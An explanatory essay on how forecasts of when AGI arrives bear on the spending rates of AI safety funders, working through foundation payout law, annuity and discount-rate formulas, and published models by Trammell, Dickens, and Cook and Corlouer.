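# How AGI timeline forecasts set the pace of AI safety philanthropy

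## Spending rates, closing dates and AI timelines

Philanthropists who fund AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, decide every year how much of their money to give away and how much to leave invested. That decision depends partly on when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A funder who expects AGI within five years, and thinks money will do little good afterwards, has reason to spend nearly everything before then, while one who expects it in forty years can let the money grow first. Foundations faced this choice long before anyone worried about AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

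### Capital, return and the 5 percent rule

A foundation typically starts with a large gift of shares or cash, which it invests as its capital. The real return is the percentage the capital earns in a year after inflation, and the spending rate is the percentage of the remaining capital that the foundation gives away in a year. If the two are equal, the capital keeps its purchasing power and the foundation can carry on indefinitely. If the spending rate is higher, the capital shrinks.

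US law requires private foundations (grantmaking charities usually funded by one donor or family) to spend a minimum amount each year. Section 4942 of the tax code, which CustomsMobile reproduces as of February 2026, sets the minimum at roughly 5 percent of the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work. The US tax authority (IRS) counts grants and reasonable administrative costs towards the minimum, but not gifts to organisations that the foundation controls. A foundation has until the end of the following year to meet each year's minimum, and the government taxes any shortfall at 30 percent. If a foundation spends more than the minimum, it can count the excess towards what it owes over the next five years.

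The rule dates from 1969. Before then, as Mintz and Hagle, in *Perpetuity or Bust* (2025), recount, neither state nor federal law made foundations pay out anything. Donors could take an immediate tax deduction while their foundations simply accumulated income, and Congress meant to end what the IRS describes as a delay in the benefit to charity. It first set the rate at 6 percent and lowered it to 5 in 1976. The number was a political compromise, but it had a logic: a foundation with fairly cautious investments should be able to meet it and still keep its real value for ever. (Senator Albert Gore Sr. wanted to go further and close every foundation after 25 years. The Senate voted him down.)

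Many perpetual foundations have since made the floor their target. Mintz and Hagle cite a study by the consultancy DeMarche Associates that compared hypothetical foundations paying out 5, 6 and 7 percent a year from 1950 to 1998. The 5 percent foundation's annual giving overtook the 7 percent foundation's after 18 years and the 6 percent foundation's after 19. The arithmetic is sound, but it treats a dollar granted in year 25 as equal to a dollar granted in year 2, and a funder who expects AGI in year 10 may well reject that assumption.

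The floor also applies only to assets that a donor has already moved into a private foundation. It does not cover shares that the donor still owns personally or donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants later. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, cites a 2020 count of almost $150 billion in such accounts in the United States. For a living donor, the relevant capital is all the wealth they intend to give, and the law governs only part of it.

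### Perpetual, lifetime and fixed-date giving

A perpetual foundation has no planned end. Other foundations aim to finish within the donor's lifetime or a set period after the donor's death. *Strategic Time Horizons in Philanthropy* (2021), from Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, calls this a conditional end date because it depends on an event whose timing is unknown. Others choose a date by which to spend all their capital, an approach known as a spend-down. According to the Johnson Center, a research centre on philanthropy, most foundations that spend down allow themselves between five and 20 years.

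Most foundations still plan to exist forever, though limited lifespans are more common among newer ones. A survey by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2020) found that about 70 percent of foundations were perpetual. It also found that nearly half of those established in the 2010s had a limited life, compared with about 20 percent of those from the 1980s. Exponent Philanthropy's *Should Your Foundation Exist Forever?* reports a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of foundations planned to exist forever, 16 percent were undecided and 9 percent planned to spend down, on average in 13 years.

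A closing date translates into a yearly sum by the same formula that a bank uses for a mortgage. Suppose the funder wants to give the same real amount every year for N years, starting a year from now, while the remaining money earns a real return r. The capital today has to cover all those payments, with each one discounted for the years its money stays invested:

capital = payout/(1 + r) + payout/(1 + r)² + … + payout/(1 + r)^N

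Summing the series and solving for the payout gives

**payout = capital × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)**

For a fund of $20 billion earning 5 percent, in today's money:

| Years until closing | Payout per year | Share of capital in the first year | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.6 billion | 23.1% | $23.1 billion |
| 10 | $2.6 billion | 13.0% | $25.9 billion |
| 20 | $1.6 billion | 8.0% | $32.1 billion |
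| 50 | $1.1 billion | 5.5% | $54.8 billion |
| Never | $1.0 billion | 5.0% | No limit |

The closing date affects a foundation's annual spending much more when it is near. A foundation that plans to close in 50 years gives only about a tenth more per year than one that never closes, while moving the close from ten years away to five adds $2 billion a year. The assumed return matters more when the closing date is distant. Raising it from 5 to 7 percent increases the 50-year payout by about a third but the five-year payout by only 6 percent, since most of the money is spent before it has had time to grow. For a funder with a short horizon, an error in the closing date therefore matters more than an error in the assumed return.

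Equal yearly payments are convenient but not required. Although the payments stay the same, the share of the fund spent each year rises. Halfway through the ten-year plan, the fund holds $11.2 billion and is giving away 23 percent of it a year, the same rate as a new five-year fund.

### What a timeline can and cannot fix

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, so using a single year from it as N in the formula ignores the rest of the distribution. The single year that people quote is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Some forecasts instead cover transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

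The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its expert panel's median forecast for AGI, under a demanding definition, was 2050. The panel gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. All three figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and other forecasters expect it far sooner.

A funder with $20 billion that adopts 2050 as its closing date has 24 years to spend the money, and the formula gives about $1.45 billion a year. If AGI arrives in 2039, the fund will still hold about $12 billion. The experts put a one-in-four chance on AGI by then, and the same chance on AGI after 2065, when the fund will have been empty for at least fifteen years. Another forecaster could have the same median of 2050 but put a quarter of the probability before 2030. A funder who accepted that forecast would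 have much stronger reasons to spend now, but the median alone would not show this.

Even with a full probability distribution over AGI arrival dates, a funder setting a spending schedule also needs to judge how much good a grant does shortly before AGI compared with one made many years earlier, and whether money will be of any use afterwards.

A donor chooses a fund's closing date, and it stays fixed until the donor changes it. The choice need not reflect any forecast. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* lists the main motives as a wish for immediate impact, a fear that later generations will stray from the donor's intentions, and family circumstances. Forecast dates, by contrast, change with the evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks three researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel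 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. A funder that changed its closing date with every such revision would have to keep changing its grant budget. Moving the close of the $20 billion fund from ten years away to six raises the yearly payout from $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion, and moving it back means cutting grants to organisations that have just hired people.

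In this respect, AGI looks more like the founder's death than a closing date set in a charter. But an actuary can estimate a founder's remaining years from millions of other lives, and there is no such record for AGI.

### The main funders

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna, and Coefficient Giving does the research and recommends the grants. Coefficient Giving began as a joint project of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015, alongside global health, farm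 animal welfare and other causes, and now expects to commit over $1 billion a year to its AI work.

When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that Tuna and Moskovitz had committed to spending down the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. In *A Letter From Our Founders*, they promise to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". That commitment does not set a spending rate. A donor of 45 who plans to finish at 85 has a forty-year horizon, and at a 5 percent return the formula gives first-year spending of only 5.8 percent of the capital, barely above the perpetual rate. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz now "approach a spend-down rate", but gave no figure.

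Several smaller funders matter too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds itself. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance, also make grants in the field. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to the field.

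### Patient and urgent giving

Early on, the partners behind Open Philanthropy asked in Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later* how to decide when to make a grant and when to save the money to give later. The possible answers range from patient giving, which means investing now to give more later, to urgent giving, which means spending now because one expects money to do less good later.

The case for patience starts from compound growth. At a 5 percent real return, $1 billion becomes $1.63 billion in ten years, so waiting ten years is better if a dollar spent then does more than about 61 percent of the good that a dollar does today. Most of the disagreement is about that percentage. In favor of patience, Mintz and Hagle list the arguments that future problems may be as serious as today's or worse, and that there may be too few capable grantees to absorb the money if every foundation spends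 quickly. In favor of spending sooner, they list the arguments that early work can resolve a problem before it grows, and that later generations will have their own, perhaps richer, philanthropists.

Economists express patience as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a funder counts later results for less than earlier ones. Trammell begins with the textbook case of a single spender with no closing date, for whom the best plan is to spend a constant share of the remaining budget:

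α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here α is the spending rate, r the investment return and δ the discount rate, while γ measures how quickly the benefit of each further dollar falls as more is spent in the same year. If every doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, γ equals 1 and the formula simplifies to α = δ. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 10 percent then raises annual spending from 1 to 10 percent of capital, whatever the investment return.

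Trammell's own contribution is about what happens when a patient and an impatient funder support the same cause. In the simplest version, the patient funder gives nothing until the impatient funder's money runs out, then takes over. A legal minimum payout like the 5 percent rule interferes with that plan. He finds that for a very patient funder who holds only a small share of the cause's money, a compulsory payout can be almost as bad as losing the entire budget.

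Benjamin Todd brought the two labels to a wider audience in 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020). (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.) He stressed that everyone who takes patience seriously still wants to spend something now, usually on AI safety and other existential risks. He gave rough numbers for the gap in a podcast, quoted in Cotton-Barratt's *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020). The most patient might give half a percent of the portfolio a year, as opposed to 4 percent. Both figures are below the legal minimum for a private foundation, and the ten-year schedule in the table above starts at more than three times the higher figure.

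In a post, Owen Cotton-Barratt warned against inferring a spending rate from someone's philosophy alone. He argued that whether to save depends on messy facts about the available grants, and that a person who cares most about the far future may still find that the best way to influence it is to spend today. He tentatively advised both the urgent and patient camps to spend rather than save at the margin, though he thought the case for saving was slightly stronger for the urgent camp.

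Coefficient Giving now strongly favours spending on AI work sooner rather than later. In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave the possibility of transformative AI within a few years as one reason to spend faster. It added that organisations need time to hire and grow, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

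## How a forecast becomes a spending rate

In Trammell's formula for a single funder with no closing date, an AGI forecast affects the spending rate through the discount rate.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose one funder pays for the whole cause, earns a return r and discounts later results at a yearly rate δ. If it spends x in a year, the good done by the last dollar is proportional to x^−η, where η is the γ of the earlier formula. Doubling a year's spending then halves the value of the last dollar if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

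A dollar left invested for t years grows to e^(rt), but the funder counts results at that date at only e^(−δt) of their full value. Under the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another cannot improve the total, so the last dollar must do equally well now or later:

x₀^−η = e^((r − δ)t) × xₜ^−η

It follows that spending should grow at (r − δ)/η a year, or shrink if δ is larger than r. The capital has to cover this whole stream of payments. A stream that starts at x₀ and grows at a rate g costs x₀/(r − g) today, so the share of capital to spend each year is r − g, or

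**spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η**

With logarithmic returns (η = 1), this again gives a spending rate of δ, because two effects of a higher investment return cancel out. A higher return makes waiting more productive, but it also makes the funder richer later, so an extra dollar will do less good then.

With a 5 percent return and a 1 percent discount rate, the funder should spend 1 percent a year if η is 1 and 3 percent if η is 2. If η is 0.5, the formula gives minus 3 percent, so no best plan exists, because returns diminish so slowly that waiting another year always looks better than spending. Trammell rules out such cases by requiring δ to be greater than r(1 − η).

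### Trammell's case for patience

Trammell set out the practical argument in a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*. He assumes a funder who doesn't value a benefit less for coming later, so the discount rate covers only the risk that the money fails to do its job, for example because of human extinction, expropriation, or trustees drifting away from the founder's values. If those risks add up to 1 percent a year and returns are logarithmic, patient funders as a group should spend 1 percent of their assets each year and invest the rest. The 2020 essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* quotes his very tentative figure of half a percent a year for drift and expropriation, based on a cursory look at institutions founded over the past thousand years.

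Funders can gain from waiting because other people are impatient. Suppose savers are indifferent between a dollar now and $1.06 next year. Perhaps four of those six cents are there because savers will be richer by then, so each dollar will matter less to them. The other two are pure impatience. A funder who cares equally about welfare in both years can gain those two cents on the dollar, compounded, for each year it waits.

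Trammell estimated that the effective altruism community, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, was spending about 5 percent of its assets a year. He thought that was a little high. He also thought there was roughly a one-in-three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended less saving.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) gives a counterexample from global health. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. If the money is instead invested at 7 percent for a century, it grows to $8.68 trillion. But if poor countries have by then reached today's American income and saving a life costs $7.5 million, that sum saves only 1.16 million lives. Trammell replied in the comments that his argument requires only that giving at some later date is probably better than giving now, not that waiting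 a century is. That is a fair answer, but it is little help to a funder who expects AGI before that later date.

Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, concluded that the argument does not necessarily extend to extinction risk, and his simple models favoured neither giving now nor giving later overall. The two cents in the example come from people discounting their own consumption, whereas a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe is buying a reduction in risk. Trammell made an exception for AI, telling Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, there is an important and fleeting opportunity to spend. He thought the answer became ambiguous again if transformative AI was more than about a decade away.

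### Adding AGI as a hazard

Suppose money does good only before AGI arrives, because afterwards either a catastrophe has made it useless or everyone is so rich that nobody needs it. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, and assume for now that h is constant. The chance that money is still useful after t years is then e^(−ht). The funder already multiplies results at that date by e^(−δt), so the combined weight is e^(−(δ + h)t), and the same rule applies with δ + h in place of δ.

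The hazard from AGI belongs in the discount rate and should not be subtracted from the investment return, r. In the comments on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, its author explains that the possibility of extinction lowers the expected value of later results but doesn't change how fast the money grows. With logarithmic returns, r drops out of the rule, so a funder who subtracted the hazard from r would conclude that AGI timelines have no effect on spending.

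A median converts directly into a hazard. If AGI is as likely as not to arrive within N years, then e^(−hN) = 1/2, and so

**h = ln 2 / N ≈ 0.693 / N**

The table applies this to a funder with a 5 percent return and a 1 percent discount rate from other causes.

| Median wait for AGI | Hazard per year | Spending rate, η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0% | no best plan | 1.0% | 3.0% |
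| 20 years | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 10.9% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 24.7% | 14.9% | 9.9% |

The hazard h raises the spending rate by h/η, where η measures how quickly returns diminish, so at η = 2 the rate rises by half the hazard. When returns diminish quickly, concentrating grants in a few years wastes money, and the funder does better to spread them out even if AGI may interrupt the plan. With a median timeline of about 17 years, δ + h equals the investment return, and the spending rate is 5 percent whatever the value of η. With shorter medians, the estimate of diminishing returns matters almost as much as the forecast.

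*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* makes the same kind of conversion. It turns a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of even odds by 2043 into a 2.97 percent yearly chance. (Its figure of 1.11 percent for a 2013 expert survey with a median of 2050 is too low. A constant hazard gives about 1.9 percent.)

These rates are lower than many people would expect from a short timeline. With a ten-year median and logarithmic returns, a $20 billion fund gives $1.6 billion in its first year, compared with $2.6 billion if it planned to close in ten years. Without that closing date, it still has about three-quarters of its capital at the median date, so there is an even chance that AGI arrives with roughly $15 billion or more unspent. The funder accepts this because in the other half of cases AGI comes later, sometimes much later, and the money is still needed.

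Trammell's paper also includes a formula for the cost of spending at the wrong rate, measured as an equivalent loss of capital. By this formula, a funder with logarithmic returns who plans for a ten-year median when five is correct spends too slowly, which is equivalent to losing 15 percent of the fund. If the same funder plans for five years when ten is correct, they spend too fast, which is equivalent to losing 22 percent.

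The hazard in the table measures only how soon money stops being useful. Wiblin said in the interview that it seemed odd for a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction to add just one percentage point to the discount rate. Trammell answered that people who imagine such a risk usually also imagine that money could reduce it. If the danger came from cosmic rays that nobody could block, the effect on timing would be small. The stronger reason for haste is leverage, which is how much a given effort changes the outcome if AGI arrives at a particular time. A funder has to estimate leverage separately.

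### Research that pays off only on arrival

Malaria nets do good every year, which fits a model that adds up yearly benefits. Safety research may do nothing until AGI arrives and then matter enormously. If its effects add up, the same weighting still applies. Let T be the unknown arrival date and u(xₛ) the contribution of spending in year s. Then

E[ ∫₀ᵀ u(xₛ) ds ] = ∫₀^∞ P(T > s) u(xₛ) ds

Spending in year s counts only if AGI has not yet arrived, so its weight is the probability that AGI has not arrived by then. With a constant hazard rate h, this weight is again e^(−hs).

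### When the hazard changes

Under a constant hazard, a funder who expects AGI in ten years, and waits ten years without seeing it, will then expect it in another ten. Few forecasters think like that. With logarithmic returns, the exact spending rate today for any timeline is 1 divided by the expected number of years in which money will still be useful, with each year discounted at δ.

A forecaster might give AGI an even chance within five years but think that, if it has not come by then, current methods have stalled and the hazard drops to 2 percent a year. The median is still five years, but the spending rate is 5.2 percent instead of the 14.9 percent in the table, because half the probability is now spread over a long future that the funder also has to pay for. A rising hazard makes less difference. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel have a median of 2050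 and imply a hazard of about 2 percent a year until 2039 and nearly 5 percent after 2050. Using that pattern instead of a constant hazard raises the spending rate only from 3.9 to about 4.3 percent.

The assumption that money becomes useless at AGI matters even more. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies a discount for AGI only to the extent that AGI leads to extinction or ends scarcity. If there is an even chance that money stays as useful after AGI as before, the spending rate for a median forecast of AGI in ten years falls from 7.9 to 1.8 percent. Numerical models can combine a full timeline forecast with other assumptions, but a funder still has to judge how likely money is to stay useful after AGI.

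### Thresholds and early scenarios

The proof for research fails if the effects of separate pieces of work can't simply be added together. Suppose safety depends on solving one problem that requires a fixed amount of work. Research then achieves nothing until it reaches that threshold, and any further work is wasted. Nobody knows where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of all the work done before the deadline. Returns then diminish as total work grows, so an extra year of work is worth most if AGI comes early, when the total is still small.

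He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival by their median estimates. But work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case. In his second model, he assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a head start persists. Work on the late case was then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case.

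Cotton-Barratt concluded only weakly in favour of more work on early scenarios, and noted that using someone else's estimates could reverse the answer. A funder who now thinks AGI is as likely in the next 20 years as in the 50 after that would replace the 0.22, the most dated input, with 1. With the other estimates unchanged, both models would favour early scenarios, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1.

### Work that must happen in sequence

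The rule treats a year's grants as a single quantity, but some work cannot start until other work is finished. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares this to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. He took it as a reason to start some research early but was unsure how early, since the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. Trammell thinks most of this problem is diminishing returns, which the rule already includes, though he acknowledges that his model does not represent the order in which work must be done.

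If every grant takes the same number of years to pay off and the hazard is constant, the delay does not change the spending rate, because every grant loses the same fraction of its value. In practice, projects differ in how long they take, so the delay affects which grants are worth making.

Ord argued that we are nearsighted about distant risks, so specific research done too early may address the wrong problem. He thought such research could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Early work that builds skills, corrects the field's direction or recruits more people might be worth ten times as much as it would be later. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly building capacity, with more of the direct research to follow. At the time, expert surveys put human-level AI some 25 to 35 years away.

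Under a 25-year median, a recruitment programme that takes ten years to produce results has a 76 percent chance of doing so before AGI. Under a five-year median, the chance is 25 percent, and to be the better choice, the programme's results would have to be more than four times as valuable as those of research that is useful immediately.

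## Spending models built for AI safety

The basic rule assumes that the benefits of separate grants add up and that money is worthless once AGI arrives. Three models built for AI safety donors use different assumptions. For a donor who expects AGI in seven to ten years, their initial spending rates are 5 percent, about 20 percent, and 25 to 35 percent a year.

### A model that values leftover money

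In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) asks whether shorter timelines call for faster spending or whether that intuition overlooks compound growth. He models all AI safety donors as a single actor who decides every ten years what share of its capital to spend on research and keeps the rest invested. AGI arrives at an unknown date. It is friendly if the research done by then has reached a required amount, which is also unknown, and otherwise it kills everyone.

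The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for both the arrival date and the amount of research required. Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, in which half the median is as likely as twice the median and a long upper tail leaves room for very late dates. The donors pick the schedule that maximises the average, over all arrival dates, of

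**chance that the research is sufficient × log(capital left when AGI arrives)**

| Median date of AGI | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050 | Up to 3% a year in the decades around the median, less afterwards |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

These yearly figures are a decade's share divided by ten, so 3 percent a year means 30 percent of the capital per decade, and 5 percent means half. A funder who spends a constant share of the remaining capital each year would need rates of 3.5 and 6.7 percent to spend the same amounts. The 6.7 percent rate, which corresponds to a ten-year median, is not far below the 7.9 percent that the basic rule gives with logarithmic returns.

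The rates stay low largely because the donors also want money left over. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover capital no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. The only cost of spending early was then the lost investment return, and the best schedule was to spend a much larger share of the capital each decade. Under some conditions, it was best to spend everything at once, in or shortly before the decade of greatest risk. He changed the model because he thought the draft had assumed its conclusion, since donors who can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it.

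With the logarithm in place, every dollar spent on research makes survival slightly less valuable, and the best schedule never empties the fund because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Because extinction counts as zero, how strongly this holds spending back depends on the arbitrary choice of monetary unit. If the donors have $10 billion and count it in dollars, its logarithm is 23, and losing half the money reduces the value of surviving by 3 percent. If they count in millions, the logarithm is 9.2 and the same loss reduces that value by 7.5 percent.

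William Kiely objected in the comments that friendly AGI would bring a future of astronomical value whether or not donors had money left. He thought donors should maximise the chance of reaching that future, and could set aside money for other causes in advance. Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI. He preferred the newer version because it gave the stronger result that shorter timelines call for faster spending even when money has other uses later.

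That defends the direction of the effect well, but not the figures of 3 and 5 percent. Kiely's version better fits a fund that exists only for AI safety, and it gives higher rates. The ten-year steps are also a problem when timelines are short. With a ten-year median, half the probability falls within the first step, where the model doesn't distinguish a grant in year one from one in year nine. The model also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly.

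Another commenter asked about allocating people instead of money, and Dickens adapted the model in reply. He supposed that the field had 1 percent of the labour it needed, that recruitment and training increased it by 20 percent a year, and that the median forecast for AGI was 2050. Under the best schedule, everyone worked on building capacity until 2050, and after that about 30 percent of each decade's labour moved to research. This takes Ord's advice to build capacity first to an extreme. Dickens was not sure he had modelled the idea correctly.

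### Cook and Corlouer's equations

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) also treats the field's donors as one funder, but divides their spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers, safe models and anything else that would help if the funder had full control of the AGI. Influence is the degree of control over how others develop AGI, for example through personal connections or policy.

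Let M be the funder's capital, R and I its stocks of research and influence, and x_R and x_I what it spends on each per year. The three stocks change as follows, where a prime means the rate of change:

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) − λ_R R

I′ = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) − λ_I I

The exponents η_R and η_I set how quickly returns diminish. A lower value means they diminish faster, the opposite of η in the basic rule. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's spending produces 23 percent more new research or 15 percent more new influence. The α terms determine whether a larger stock makes the next unit cheaper. Cook and Corlouer set α to zero for research and 0.3 for influence, reasoning that trusted people find it easier to win more trust.

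Both stocks also decay. Research loses 3 percent a year as methods change, and influence loses 25 percent, which halves it in under three years. The factor c(t) represents competition. Cook and Corlouer guess that by 2022 a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

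S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ measures how easily research and influence can substitute for each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits the total. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but can't be solved without some influence over the developers.

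The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives at time t, is then an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

(Cook and Corlouer's technical description leaves out the division, but a simplified version of the model in the same work has it.) S₀ is the preparedness at which success becomes as likely as failure, and l is the steepness of the curve. Far below S₀, each extra unit of preparedness helps more than the one before it, and above S₀ each one helps less. The funder maximises

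**U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt**

where p(t) is the AGI timeline and d a discount rate of 2 percent for other catastrophes and similar risks. Money left over after AGI has no value. The equations have no exact solution, so a program searches for the best schedule numerically, and it does not always find it.

### What they found

The table shows the share of capital to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The easy case assumes a 25 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, the medium case 10 percent and the hard case 4 percent. The curve is also less steep in the harder cases.

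| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Roughly half the money goes to research and half to influence. The two lower figures in the hard row are uncertain because Cook and Corlouer report them inconsistently. For the 2040 median, they give 8 percent in one passage and 6 in another, and for 2050 they give 5, 6.5 and 9. If 6 and 9 are correct, a longer timeline raises spending in the hard case.

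They estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year. For Open Philanthropy, they guessed that a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for AI, and divided the $80 million it spent on AI risk in 2021 by that amount. If the share was a twelfth, the rate was over 5 percent, and the gap between actual and recommended spending mostly disappears for the lowest recommended rates in the table.

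Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedules with one that spends 4 percent a year forever. At medium difficulty, the best schedule improved the discounted chance of success by at least 39 percent with a 2030 median, 15 percent with a 2040 median and 12 percent with a 2050 median. (In their discussion, they give the 2040 gain as around 30 percent, which does not match their table.) In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain was under 2 percent. So a funder in the medium 2040 case who spends at a third of the recommended rate still gets about 87 percent of the achievable benefit. They also tried a schedule that spends exactly what the capital earns, and the best schedule usually beat it by only 5 to 15 percent.

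Because this model's curve is S-shaped, the share of capital a funder should spend depends on the size of the fund, which it does not under the basic rule. A funder with ten times the capital spends a much higher share because it can quickly reach the steep part of the curve, while a funder with a tenth of the capital saves to reach it later. Ten times the capital raises the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.67, and half the capital lowers it to 0.22.

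The curve occasionally justifies saving even when AGI is probably near. Cook and Corlouer found this with a median AGI arrival date of 2030, a 0.1 percent chance of success if AGI came immediately, and a low discount rate. The funder did better to prepare for the chance of a late arrival because so little could help in the next few years. But if influence is hard to replace with research and is quickly becoming more expensive, the funder should spend fast even with a median of 2050.

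Spending rises when returns diminish less sharply. It also rises if research becomes easier to divide among many people as it accumulates and, more surprisingly, if research becomes harder to divide. The modelers could not explain the last result and left it for later work.

### The fire alarm

The results so far assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", in which the funder learns that AGI is coming soon, and when, and can spend part of its reserve before then. Their best guess is that the warning would last half a year, based on how far a less careful laboratory might be behind a leading one that was holding back an unsafe system.

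An alarm that lets the funder spend 10 percent of its money over six months raises the discounted chance of success by 36 percent, and one that lets it spend 20 percent over a year raises it by 56 percent. Even though a reserve is this useful, the best schedule has the funder spend more before the alarm. One likely reason is that, in the model, last-minute work goes further when the funder already has research and influence to build on.

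The size of these gains is hard to trust because it depends on the unit of money. The equations give research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Leaving aside the effect of the existing stock, spending at a rate of $100 million a year produces 32 percent as much research after the alarm as before it if money is measured in millions of dollars, but only 1 percent as much if it is measured in dollars. The main results assume no alarm, so this problem does not affect them.

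### Forty inputs and one donor's fortune

The user has to set about 40 parameters. The published estimates are Cook's, and he says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes only five. Some of the values are inconsistent. The steepness of the curve for medium difficulty is 0.10 in one place and 0.15 in another, and Open Philanthropy's total AI giving is $157 million in one calculation and $243.5 million in another.

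The capital estimate aged worst, because more than half the wealth it counted disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed a few weeks after publication. Cook and Corlouer had put the wealth committed to effective altruism at $32.3 billion, with $8.2 billion from Moskovitz, $17 billion from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and $7.1 billion from others. They allotted roughly 15 percent to AI safety and started the model with $4 billion.

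The loss of Bankman-Fried's money also undermines the growth rate. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the total had been $10 billion in 2015 and calculated that it had since grown by 21 percent a year. They then let the funder's capital grow at 20 percent at first, falling towards 8.5 percent over about ten years. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the same comparison gives 6 or 7 percent a year. Even before the loss, the calculation counted a new billionaire's arrival as investment growth, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their equations represent such arrivals poorly.

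At a recommended spending rate of 12 percent, a fund still grows if its capital is growing at 20 percent, but it shrinks if growth is 6 percent. In tests with slower growth, including a flat 5 percent, the best spending rate fell but stayed above both the growth rate and the rate at which the community was spending.

They list other simplifications. The model ignores safety research that others fund, which they consider its biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines. It also assumes that no amount of influence can delay AGI, and that returns to spending diminish in the same way in every year.

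### Uncertainty about everything at once

In late November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation that is more relevant to what a funder should do. The table above is for a funder who is sure of the difficulty, the growth rate and everything else except the arrival date. In the simulation, Cook drew nearly all the parameters at random from ranges, many times over, and looked for spending schedules that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until then and 6 percent afterwards.

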